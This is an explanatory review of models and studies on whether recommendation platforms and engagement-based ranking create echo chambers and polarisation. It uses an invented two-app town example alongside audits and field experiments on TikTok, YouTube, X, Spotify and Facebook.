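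Personalisation, which already limits the learning explanation, is also the main objection to applying these models to recommendation platforms. A platform that gives each resident a different feed occupies every point on Hotelling's line at once, so it does not have to choose between the two sides, and no rival can attract its users by being closer to their tastes. Personalisation also weakens the link between competition and specialised news. Perego and Yuksel found that as the number of firms grows, each voter comes closer to having a source that fits her exactly, but one platform with personalised feeds could provide that without competitors.

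Even with perfect personalisation, platforms would still have a reason to differ in something that a feed can't adjust for each person. Two apps that both suit everybody are interchangeable, which companies in the models with prices try to avoid.

Moderation applies to a platform as a whole. A filter can hide a post from people who would dislike it, but a ban also removes it for those who would have enjoyed it. Tech Policy Press' *The Conservative Political Playbook Driving the FTC Platform Censorship Inquiry* describes moderation policies as one of the main ways in which platforms compete for audiences and advertisers. Ownership and reputation also belong to the whole platform. If Alder's owner campaigns for the bypass, opponents may leave even though their own feeds have not changed. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026), part of a series on the politics of X, accordingly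 treats X's user base, moderation and algorithm as separate questions.

Reputation can again give an app a single position on the line. Suppose the owner's campaign leads every resident to place Alder at 0.7, whatever her feed contains, and Birch is run to maximise its audience. If everybody uses one of the two apps, Birch's best position is just below 0.7, where it gets 70% of the town and 71% of its users oppose the road. If residents ignore any app more than 0.35 away from them, Birch's best position is 0.35, where it gets 52.5% of the town and 95% of its users are opponents. In both cases all of Alder's users are supporters, so both apps have lopsided majorities even if every feed is perfectly personalised.

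The division requires a rival, because without Birch, opponents who disliked Alder's owner would have had no other app to go to. But rivalry doesn't explain why the owner took a side. An owner who cared only about audience size would move Alder back towards the middle, so one who stays at 0.7 must either value the cause itself or earn more from each remaining user.

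## The view that the pursuit of engagement does the harm, with or without rivals

A platform without rivals can still have a reason to divide its users, because people may share more when their opponents aren't watching. This holds even if the company has no political aims, as long as it earns more when its users are more active.

### Why a lone platform might separate its users

*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) describes how an article passes from user to user on a single platform. Each recipient can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means calling it out as misleading. Users gain from sharing truthful articles and lose from sharing misleading ones. Sharers also gain when others share the article after them, and lose when others call it out. Users can see which side the article takes and how reliable articles of its kind are, but not whether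 this one is truthful.

Suppose that truthful articles always reach the right conclusion and that misleading ones are right half the time. If a fraction $\varphi$ of such articles is truthful, a reader who already gave the conclusion a probability $b$ believes that the article is truthful with probability

$$\pi = \frac{b\varphi}{b\varphi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varphi)}$$

In an example adapted from the paper, an article on the town's app Alder claims that the bypass would cut traffic. Half the residents support the road and think the claim has a 75% chance of being true. The other half oppose the road and put the chance at 25%. One in three articles of this kind is truthful, so supporters think there is a 43% chance that this article is truthful, and opponents think there is a 20% chance.

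Sharing the article is worth 1 if it is truthful and −1 if it isn't, so a supporter expects −0.14 from the article itself. Other people's reactions add half the difference between the fraction of the town that shares it and the fraction that calls it out. If Alder shows the article only to supporters and they all share it, the reactions are worth 0.25 to each of them. The total is 0.11, so they share it.

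Now suppose Alder shows the article to everybody. Calling it out is worth 1 if it is misleading and takes 0.75 in effort either way, so opponents expect to gain 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 and call it out. If supporters shared it, the praise and the criticism would cancel out, leaving each supporter with −0.14, so nobody shares it. Alder therefore hides the article from opponents so that supporters, who make up half the town, will share it.

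Alder would instead show a more reliable article to the whole town, because that gets the most activity. Once at least 40% of such articles are truthful, opponents will share one too, as long as everybody else does.

Fear of criticism discourages people from sharing articles, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the discipline effect. A platform can remove that fear by surrounding users with allies, but an article that stays among allies reaches fewer people (the circulation effect). Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a platform which maximises sharing, and can identify its users' views precisely enough, separates the two sides completely when an article's reliability is below some threshold and connects everybody when it is above. The most extreme left-wing user then sees every left-wing article but only the reliable right-wing ones.

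The threshold rises when people already disagree more. If supporters gave the claim a 90% chance of being true and opponents 10%, opponents would share the article only if at least 62.5% of such articles were truthful. There would then be many more cases in which Alder gained nothing from reaching them. But the model takes users' opinions as given, so it explains why a polarised public might get filter bubbles without explaining how filter bubbles polarise the public.

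Removing misleading articles can backfire because the platform changes who sees the rest. If a regulator removes 30% of the misleading articles, about 42% of those left on the platform are truthful, so Alder starts showing every article to everyone. Misleading articles previously reached half the town. The remaining 70% of them now reach the whole town, so their total reach grows by 40%. In this example, the policy reduces misinformation only if the regulator removes less than a quarter of the misleading articles or more than half.

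The argument depends heavily on what counts as engagement. Acemoglu and colleagues count only shares. X's ranking formula also includes replies, and a company that profits from angry replies might earn more by showing an article to the people most likely to attack it. That would end the filter bubble but might increase affective polarisation.

In *AI and Social Media* (2025), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius added elections. Voters in filter bubbles encounter fewer arguments against their views and become more polarised, and the parties respond by moving apart. Close competition between parties also gives the platform more reason to rely on targeted advertising instead of subscriptions, and the ads polarise voters further. These effects don't arise if one party is dominant. The competition in this model is between parties, so we can't infer from it what a second platform would do.

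### A ranking that favours the most active

A platform can also push people apart without deciding who sees which article. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) modelled a list of news items that the platform orders by popularity. Each click on an item adds one point, and each "highlight", such as a like or share, adds a further $\eta$ points. Items with more points rank higher, and people are more likely to click on items near the top.

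Most people in the model prefer to click on items from their own side. They highlight an item only if it is close to their own view, and people with more extreme views do so more often. In the simplest version, the probability that a person is the kind who highlights at all is

$$p_A(x) = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where $x$ is the distance of her view from the centre and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of views. At half a standard deviation from the centre, this probability is 12%. At two standard deviations, it is 86%.

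Suppose 5 of every 100 people who click on a moderate clip about the bypass also share it, compared with 20 of every 100 for an extreme clip. If $\eta$ is 0, both clips get 100 points from 100 clicks. If $\eta$ is 10, the moderate clip gets 150 and the extreme one 300. The extreme clip then rises in the list, and more people click on it, including some who would not share it.

Germano and colleagues proved that raising $\eta$ increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. They define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation as the gap between what left-wing and right-wing users click on. This gap is neither ideological nor affective polarisation in the usual sense.

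They then gave each side its own list. A click by someone on the other side counts for $1-\lambda$ of a click by someone on the same side, so $\lambda$ measures personalisation. Raising $\lambda$ widens the gap between the two sides' clicks and increases engagement, but has no effect on misinformation.

When $\lambda$ is 0, everybody sees the same list, so there is no filter bubble. But a ranking that rewards highlights still fills the top of the list with extreme items from both sides. Germano and colleagues suggest that this may also make people think the public is more polarised than it is.

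All of this depends on extreme users being the most active, since the extra weight wouldn't favour the extremes if moderates shared as readily. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with strong political leanings did much of the sharing of political news. The pattern was absent for sport and entertainment, so the model probably applies to only part of a typical feed. They also cite surveys from around the time of a 2018 change in Facebook's ranking.

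D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants saw a ranked list of up to ten news articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it. Their choices changed the ranking for later participants. One version of the site had no personalisation and gave no extra weight to highlights. In the other, which had strong personalisation and gave highlights a lot of extra weight, people's clicks became more extreme and the two sides' clicks moved further apart.

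This supports the causal story, at least for clicks. However, the experiment changed both settings at once, so only simulations separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

### What a rival changes

If ranking by engagement makes a platform worse, people might leave for a better one, and the fear of losing them might restrain the company. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *Addictive Platform Design* (2026), models this possibility. An incumbent and an entrant each choose what share of their content is harmful, meaning it lowers users' well-being but makes them spend more time on the platform. Users then pick a platform. When both have the same share of harmful content, everyone at least slightly prefers the incumbent. Some users, called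 rational, take the harm into account when they choose, while the rest, called naive, overlook it.

Suppose Alder is the incumbent app and Birch the entrant. The numbers in this example are invented. If a share $h$ of the content is harmful, a resident's well-being is $1.2 - 2h$ on Alder, $1 - 2h$ on Birch and 0 if she uses neither. Naive residents think their well-being is $1.2 + 0.2h$ on Alder and $1 + 0.2h$ on Birch. Every resident spends $1 + h$ hours a day on the app she chooses, and each app earns money in proportion to those hours.

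When Alder has no rival, it can keep the rational residents by limiting harmful content to 60%, which leaves them with a well-being of 0. It then gets 1.6 hours from every resident. If it shows only harmful content instead, it gets 2 hours from each naive resident and none from the rational ones. The second option yields more total hours only if fewer than 20% of residents are rational.

Birch can offer rational residents a well-being of up to 1, so to be sure of keeping them Alder must limit harmful content to 10%, which earns it only 1.1 hours per resident. This yields more total hours than exploiting the naive residents if at least 45% of the town is rational. The threat from Birch therefore reduces the hours Alder can get while keeping rational residents, and Alder may give up on them.

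| Rational share of residents | Alder alone | Alder with Birch as a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only harmful content; well-being is −0.8 for naive residents and 0 for rational ones, who stay away | The same well-being for both groups, although rational residents now use Birch |
| 30% | 60% harmful content; well-being is 0 for everyone | Alder usually shows only harmful content; average well-being is about −0.67 for naive residents and 0.1 for rational ones |
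| 60% | 60% harmful content; well-being is 0 for everyone | 10% harmful content; everyone stays on Alder and has a well-being of 1 |

In the middle row, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If Alder gives up on the rational residents, Birch can raise its harmful content to 50% without losing them. Alder could then profitably win them back with a slightly better offer, and Birch would have to improve again. In equilibrium, both companies choose unpredictably, and Alder shows nothing but harmful content about 87% of the time.

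In the bottom row, Birch has no users, yet everyone in town benefits from its existence. The main theorem, which appears in both versions, rests on the same logic. All else equal, users are better off in an equilibrium where they all join the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant. The incumbent can keep everyone only by treating rational users well. Once the two kinds of user have separated, the platform with the naive users can show them as much harmful content as it likes. Rational users then have no good alternative to their own platform, so it can treat them badly too.

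The versions differ in how much they conclude from this. In 2025, Banchio and colleagues wrote that regulation which drives users away from the incumbent makes all users worse off. In 2026, they wrote only that such migration can harm users. The weaker wording fits the theorem better, since the theorem compares outcomes under the same conditions and a regulation that weakens the incumbent also changes those conditions. The later introduction also compares competition with monopoly. If few users are rational, competition doesn't change users' welfare. If the incumbent's advantage is large enough, competition helps when many users are rational and hurts when the share is in between. In both versions, the researchers find that making more people aware of the harm can improve what platforms show while increasing the incumbent's market share.

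Harmful content in this model differs from an echo chamber. It could be an endless stream of dance videos that keeps people up at night, while a feed of articles that all oppose the bypass might not harm its readers. The model's users have no political views and differ in whether they notice the harm. Applying the result to echo chambers requires assuming that like-minded content keeps people on the platform and harms them without their noticing.

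Competition can also fail to prevent harm because of how platforms make money. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, studied advertising that makes naive users too optimistic about products. They found that these ads still harm users when several platforms compete, because the ads weaken competition between the platforms.

### Rivals and experiments with a user's taste

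A rival may also affect how much a platform explores. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022) modelled one user whose tastes the platforms learn from her reactions. They compared a single platform with two that she can switch between at any moment. In their model, a myopic algorithm never explores, while a forward-looking one sometimes does so by showing her niche content.

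Suppose Alder has ten clips to show a resident. A mainstream clip is always worth 5 to her. There is a 30% chance that she likes birdwatching, in which case every birdwatching clip is worth 10 to her. Otherwise they are worth nothing, and the first one reveals which. Ten mainstream clips are worth 50. If Alder starts with birdwatching and switches to mainstream clips if she doesn't like it, the ten clips are worth 100 if she does and 45 if she doesn't, or 61.5 on average. A patient company with no rival would therefore try birdwatching. But the first birdwatching clip is worth only 3 to her on average, so if she cares only about the next clip, she will go to Birch for something mainstream.

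This is why two competing platforms in the model explore less than a monopolist and recommend less niche content. How far ahead each can look depends on the user's patience, not the company's, and if she has none, the myopic algorithm is the best either can do. Less exploration doesn't necessarily make her worse off. Cao and colleagues found that a forward-looking algorithm can hurt an impatient user under monopoly, because the company experiments on her more than she would like, but always benefits her under competition.

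Less exploration has an ambiguous effect on echo chambers. A platform that explores less may never discover that an opponent of the bypass enjoys hearing the other side, but it shows more mainstream content, which gives people more in common. Platforms can also learn from similar users, which reduces the need to experiment on each person, but Cao and colleagues leave this out.

### The objection that people want what engages them

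People choose what to click, watch and share, so high engagement may simply mean that a platform gives them what they want. Judge Boasberg reasoned similarly when he relied on the time people spent watching Instagram's short videos. Different models support different answers to this objection.

Germano and colleagues accept that people may enjoy like-minded news. When $\eta$ is 0, a like affects nobody else, and they see no conflict between the platform's interests and society's. When $\eta$ is positive, each like also changes what other people see, and the person clicking has no reason to take that into account. Their proposed tax on highlights treats this harm like pollution. Their argument doesn't assume that people misjudge their own interests.

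The users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of misinformation don't misjudge their own interests either. In the example with the traffic article, supporters are better off in the filter bubble by their own standards, since each gets 0.11 instead of 0. The paper counts the bubble as harmful because it measures welfare by how close people's beliefs are to the truth. Someone who thinks people's enjoyment should count for more could accept the model but reject this conclusion.

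Banchio and colleagues instead deny that people's choices show what is good for them. They cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have problems with self-control, and an earlier study in which people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse. This replies directly to the objection, but it depends mostly on defining harmful content as content that lowers well-being. The evidence also concerns social media use in general, so it doesn't establish that people who read mostly like-minded political posts would, on reflection, prefer to read something else.

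## Do recommender feeds narrow what each person sees?

A feed can be narrow because of how the platform ranks posts or because of what its user chooses. Suppose an opponent of the bypass watches whatever her app, Alder, recommends, and 70% of those clips oppose the road. The recommender has made her viewing more one-sided if she would have picked 50% by herself, and less one-sided if she would have picked 85%. Researchers can measure the 70%, but they can't observe the same person over the same weeks without the recommender. Their methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the percentage she would have picked by herself.

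### Simulations on past ratings

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated the users. They began with 94,157 ratings from 1,000 people on the film site MovieLens and trained a standard recommender to predict further ratings. In each round, the program recommended 100 new films to each simulated user, added them to the data and retrained the model. To measure diversity, they described each film by its relevance to 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" and "scenic", and took the average distance between all pairs of a user's $n$ films:

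$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(m_i, m_j)$$

Average diversity fell from 6.75 to 6.30 after ten rounds and was lower still after 40. Noordeh and colleagues describe the ten-round fall as a seven-sigma effect, meaning chance is very unlikely to explain it, but the fall is only about 7%. Ten rounds amount to 1,000 films, or one a day for nearly three years. The researchers then tried to widen one user's recommendations by changing only her own ratings, for example by giving high marks to films unlike any she had seen, but nothing they tried made a significant difference.

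The simulation assumes that people watch everything the system recommends and give each film the exact rating the model predicted. The model therefore retrains on its own predictions, and a user who gets tired of war films has no way to show it. The simulation shows what the loop does when people add no new information. Real MovieLens users seem to behave differently. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of the site in which recommendations helped users who followed them explore, and slowed the narrowing.

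### Audits with automated accounts

In an audit, researchers create accounts that follow a script, then record what the platform shows those accounts. Because the script fixes the accounts' behaviour, an audit can show how a platform responds to a given interest.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave most accounts a position on vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics, and an interest in cooking videos as a neutral comparison. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's interests. If it did, the account played it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it after a second or two.

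When accounts started with equal numbers of videos on cooking and a contested topic, cooking soon made up most of the feed and the contested topic almost disappeared. Other accounts started with the contested topic alone and liked recipes only when they came up. In their feeds, cooking gradually replaced every topic except US politics. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in climate change saw a total of six videos about it. The eight interested in vaccines saw 126 on that topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, and the politics accounts 5,117.

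All these feeds became narrow in topic, but a climate sceptic who mostly sees recipes is not in an echo chamber about the climate. The politics accounts came closer to an echo chamber, since most of the political videos they saw favoured the account's own side. That imbalance didn't grow over the 15 days, so the audit doesn't support the idea that feeds gradually become more one-sided.

Four more accounts liked content from both sides of US politics equally, but their feeds leaned heavily to the left, and slightly more so by the end. Pecher and colleagues think the news at the time and the popularity of particular videos may explain the lean.

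By contrast, an audit of TikTok during the 2024 US election found that automated accounts set up to favour either party saw more content from their own side than accounts with no political history did. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with these accounts in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. According to the preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching what TikTok recommended.

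*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. The Democratic feeds were therefore more diverse by a simple count of viewpoints, but most of the opposing content they showed attacked Democrats.

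The supply of partisan videos was uneven, so it is hard to tell whether TikTok's ranking favoured one side. In the preprint's tests, differences in likes, views, comments and followers did not explain the gap. But the researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, about a quarter of those TikTok recommended.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes 120 automated accounts that collected posts on X for six weeks around the same election. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more from people on their own side and less from their opponents. Accounts that didn't follow anyone got a right-leaning feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises a 2021 audit of X, then called Twitter, in which the algorithmic feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan ones.

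These audits probably overstate how much most people's feeds narrow. An account that likes and bookmarks every matching video, and never watches anything else out of curiosity, gives the platform a much clearer signal than a person does. The audits also don't measure what a person with the same interests would have chosen without recommendations.

### Records of real users

Records of real users avoid the artificial script, but people who rely on recommendations may differ in other ways from people who don't.

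Ge and colleagues used logs from early 2019 to compare two groups of users on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Followers had clicked on something in at least 80% of the pages of recommendations they saw, and ignorers in at most 20%. Over three months, the diversity of the items Taobao showed to followers fell by about 0.6%, from 1.0945 to 1.0882, while for ignorers it barely changed.

Ge and colleagues also sorted people into clusters with similar interests at the beginning and end of the period and measured how well the two groupings matched. A score of 1 means the same people stayed together, and 0 means the match was no better than chance. Based on clicks, followers scored 0.099 and ignorers 0.077. Based on purchases, followers and ignorers scored about the same. They conclude that recommendations reinforce what people click on more than what they buy. But all these scores are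 close to zero, so either the followers' interests also changed a great deal or the clusters were unstable. It is also unclear whether following recommendations kept people's interests steadier, since people with steady interests may find more recommendations worth clicking.

The same problem affects a much larger study of music. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. Counting different songs wouldn't distinguish a person who plays two Beatles songs and one by John Lennon from a person who plays Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis. They therefore represented each song as a vector $s_j$, with songs that often share a playlist pointing in similar directions. If a listener plays song $j$ a total of $w_j$ times, and $\mu$ is the average of all her plays, her score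 is

$$GS = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,\frac{s_j\cdot\mu}{\lVert s_j\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

A higher score means narrower listening. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1. Someone who splits her plays equally between two songs with equal-length vectors at right angles scores 0.71.

Most Spotify listeners chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify's algorithms chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over a year also chose more of their music themselves and relied less on recommendations. This could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, or that people who want variety go looking for it.

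Smaller studies can collect more detail with users' consent. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes one in which 347 TikTok users donated their data. Their feeds narrowed quickly in response to their actions, especially liking videos or following accounts. This suggests that the narrowing in audits is not just a product of scripts, although people also tend to like and follow more of what already interests them.

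Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded both what an algorithm offered and what people chose. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, several hundred volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their search results, and the researchers also collected records of the sites these volunteers visited. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

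| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two camps fairly similar news, and people's own choices produced most of the difference. Their search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained even the small gap in what Google showed them. This may not apply to feeds, because people decide what to search for on Google, while on TikTok they mostly decide whether to keep watching what the app has chosen.

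### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one taking the top sidebar video, another a random sidebar video and the third a random homepage video.

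The difference in partisanship between the videos a person watched and the recommended ones measures how much partisanship the person's own choices add. This difference was small for centrist viewers. The videos recommended to far-right viewers were less partisan than the ones they had watched, and the gap was largest for the most partisan viewers. These viewers resemble Alder's user who opposes the bypass and would have picked 85% by herself.

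Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. After accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

The accounts ran in early 2023, four years after YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content, so the results don't show whether the older system pushed people towards extremes. The panel also covered only desktop computers. More fundamentally, the histories already included videos people had found through recommendations. The experiment therefore compares people's usual viewing with watching only recommended videos, and can't show what they would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. It also measures partisanship, not variety, so a feed of sixty moderate videos about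 one football club would count as moderate despite being very narrow.

### Experiments with real users

A platform can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning its users to different rankings. Anderson and colleagues did this for one week with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, across seven popular playlists. One group heard songs chosen for general popularity, and the other two heard songs that algorithms matched to their tastes. Judging by how often people played or skipped songs, personalisation worked better for everyone, especially people with narrow tastes.

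This gives a platform that ranks by immediate engagement a reason to give people with narrow tastes more of the same. The long-term incentive may differ. Among equally active listeners, those with varied tastes were much less likely to leave Spotify and much more likely to start paying for it, although Anderson and colleagues don't claim that variety was the cause.

The playlist test didn't measure whether people's listening became narrower. Anderson and colleagues cite another field experiment on Spotify, by David Holtz and colleagues, which suggests that personalised recommendations reduce diversity. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between chosen and recommended music, because random assignment rules out the possibility that people with narrow tastes rely more on recommendations.

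An experiment compares only the rankings that a company is willing to test. If only a small fraction of users get the new ranking, the model still trains mostly on data from everyone else, so the experiment may miss what would happen if the whole platform switched and the model were retrained.

### How definitions change the verdict

Researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist, which is unsurprising given their different methods. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media, of which 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies of who interacts with whom mostly found echo chambers, while studies of everything people read and watch mostly didn't.

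An invented example shows how studies of the same person can reach both results. In a month, an opponent of the bypass reposts 18 posts by other opponents and two by supporters. A common measure of homophily takes a person's contacts outside their own group, subtracts those within it, and divides by the total. Her score is (2 − 18)/20 = −0.8, close to the minimum of −1, so a study of reposts would place her in an echo chamber. But her feed that month contained 600 posts by opponents and 400 by supporters, so a study of exposure would find that she often sees the other side. A survey that included her newspaper and television would probably find even more variety.

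Many of the 76 studies measured whom people interact with, so the count of 76 to 26 does not measure whether feeds narrow what people see. People who interact a lot are also more politically committed than the average user. Hartmann and colleagues add that 54 of the studies concerned the United States and that few covered TikTok or Instagram, where data are hard to get.

Only seven of the studies used behavioural data to compare platforms. Studies of one platform can overstate how narrow a person's information is. If someone spends half her news time on Alder, where 90% of clips oppose the road, and half watching balanced television news, only 70% of what she sees opposes it. But if she spends the other half on Birch, and 90% of the clips she sees there also oppose the road, using two apps adds no balance.

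Researchers who study only one platform can also mistake a move to another platform for a change in what people see overall. If a user starts getting her political content from a second platform, her feed on the first may fill up with recipes and seem less political, although she sees as much politics as before. According to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, users of the right-wing network Parler also moved when it shut down, replacing the conspiratorial content they had seen there with similar material from elsewhere.

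### The answer for shopping, music, video and news

Evidence from Taobao shows a tiny narrowing in online shopping. It appears in what the site recommends and what people click on, but much less in what they buy. People's steady tastes may explain part of it.

The evidence is stronger for music. Spotify's recommendations are less varied than most people's own choices, and the field experiment suggests that personalisation is part of the cause.

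Whether video feeds narrow what people see depends on the platform and on what "narrow" means. TikTok concentrates a feed on a few topics, which can mean more politics or hardly any. At least in 2023, YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than what its most partisan viewers chose, though they weren't necessarily varied.

For news and politics, feeds on TikTok and X show partisan accounts mostly content from their own side, while Google's search results differ little between the parties' supporters. In the studies of Google and YouTube, people's choices were more partisan than the results or recommendations they were shown. This supports the view that users divide themselves, but only on those two services. On TikTok, people have less control over what comes next, so the algorithm could matter more.

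## Does a narrower feed change what people believe?

In De Pasquale and colleagues' model of drifting opinions, α is the fraction of the distance that a person moves towards each item she sees. How far a one-sided feed polarises opinion depends on α, and field experiments come closest to measuring it. Researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave everyone else's alone, and then survey both groups. They usually measure hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They express many other effects in standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of the population to the 54th percentile.

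### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and published the first results in 2023. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Over three months, the new feed had no significant effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge. But the feed changed several things at once, so opposing effects could have cancelled out.

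Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the echo chamber more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they demoted all content from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side in half of these users' feeds. The share of the feed from such sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because more than half of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning.

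After the election, Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. For seven of them, the estimated effect was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. For the eighth, people's votes and views of the candidates became slightly more consistent with their ideology, the opposite of what the echo chamber theory predicts, but this effect was not statistically significant. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of the eight. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups was significant either.

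One likely reason is that people see little politics on Facebook. For the median American user, 6.9% of posts were political. At that rate, someone who views 267 posts a day, the control group's average, sees about 18 political ones. If just over half of those come from the user's own side, cutting the posts from that side by a third removes about three a day.

The experiment also made feeds less one-sided, because Nyhan and colleagues thought it unethical to make them more one-sided. They point out that a narrower feed could increase polarisation even if a broader one doesn't reduce it.

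### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, each person began by watching a video about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from either side. Each person then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to four times. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, two did.

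The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted recommendations had a significant effect on opinions in only two cases, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos grew more extreme or stayed the same.

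The treatment was weak, though. Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. With four choices each, that is less than half a video per person. The videos could persuade people a little, since the side taken by the opening video, which people couldn't choose, slightly affected moderates' opinions when slanted recommendations followed it. Sessions also lasted only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months or years of viewing.

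### Demoting hostile posts

In the Facebook experiment, posts counted as like-minded if they came from someone who shared the user's politics, even if they were just holiday photos. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead selected posts by what they expressed, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an early version of a paper that *Science* published in 2025. A language model scored political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

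In one experiment, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and then reordered them for a week. It moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. For others, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from their own side. Compared with control groups whose feeds stayed the same, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. The treatments also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they later remembered feeling.

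A larger and longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two promoted posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The third showed posts that defied party stereotypes, the fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties' supporters, and the fifth added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

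Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, which was significant at the 5% level. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only two rankings had a significant effect by themselves. Promoting constructive posts and demoting outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

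The size of this sample is somewhat misleading, because it includes everyone who kept the extension for a week and completed at least one survey. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effect smaller.

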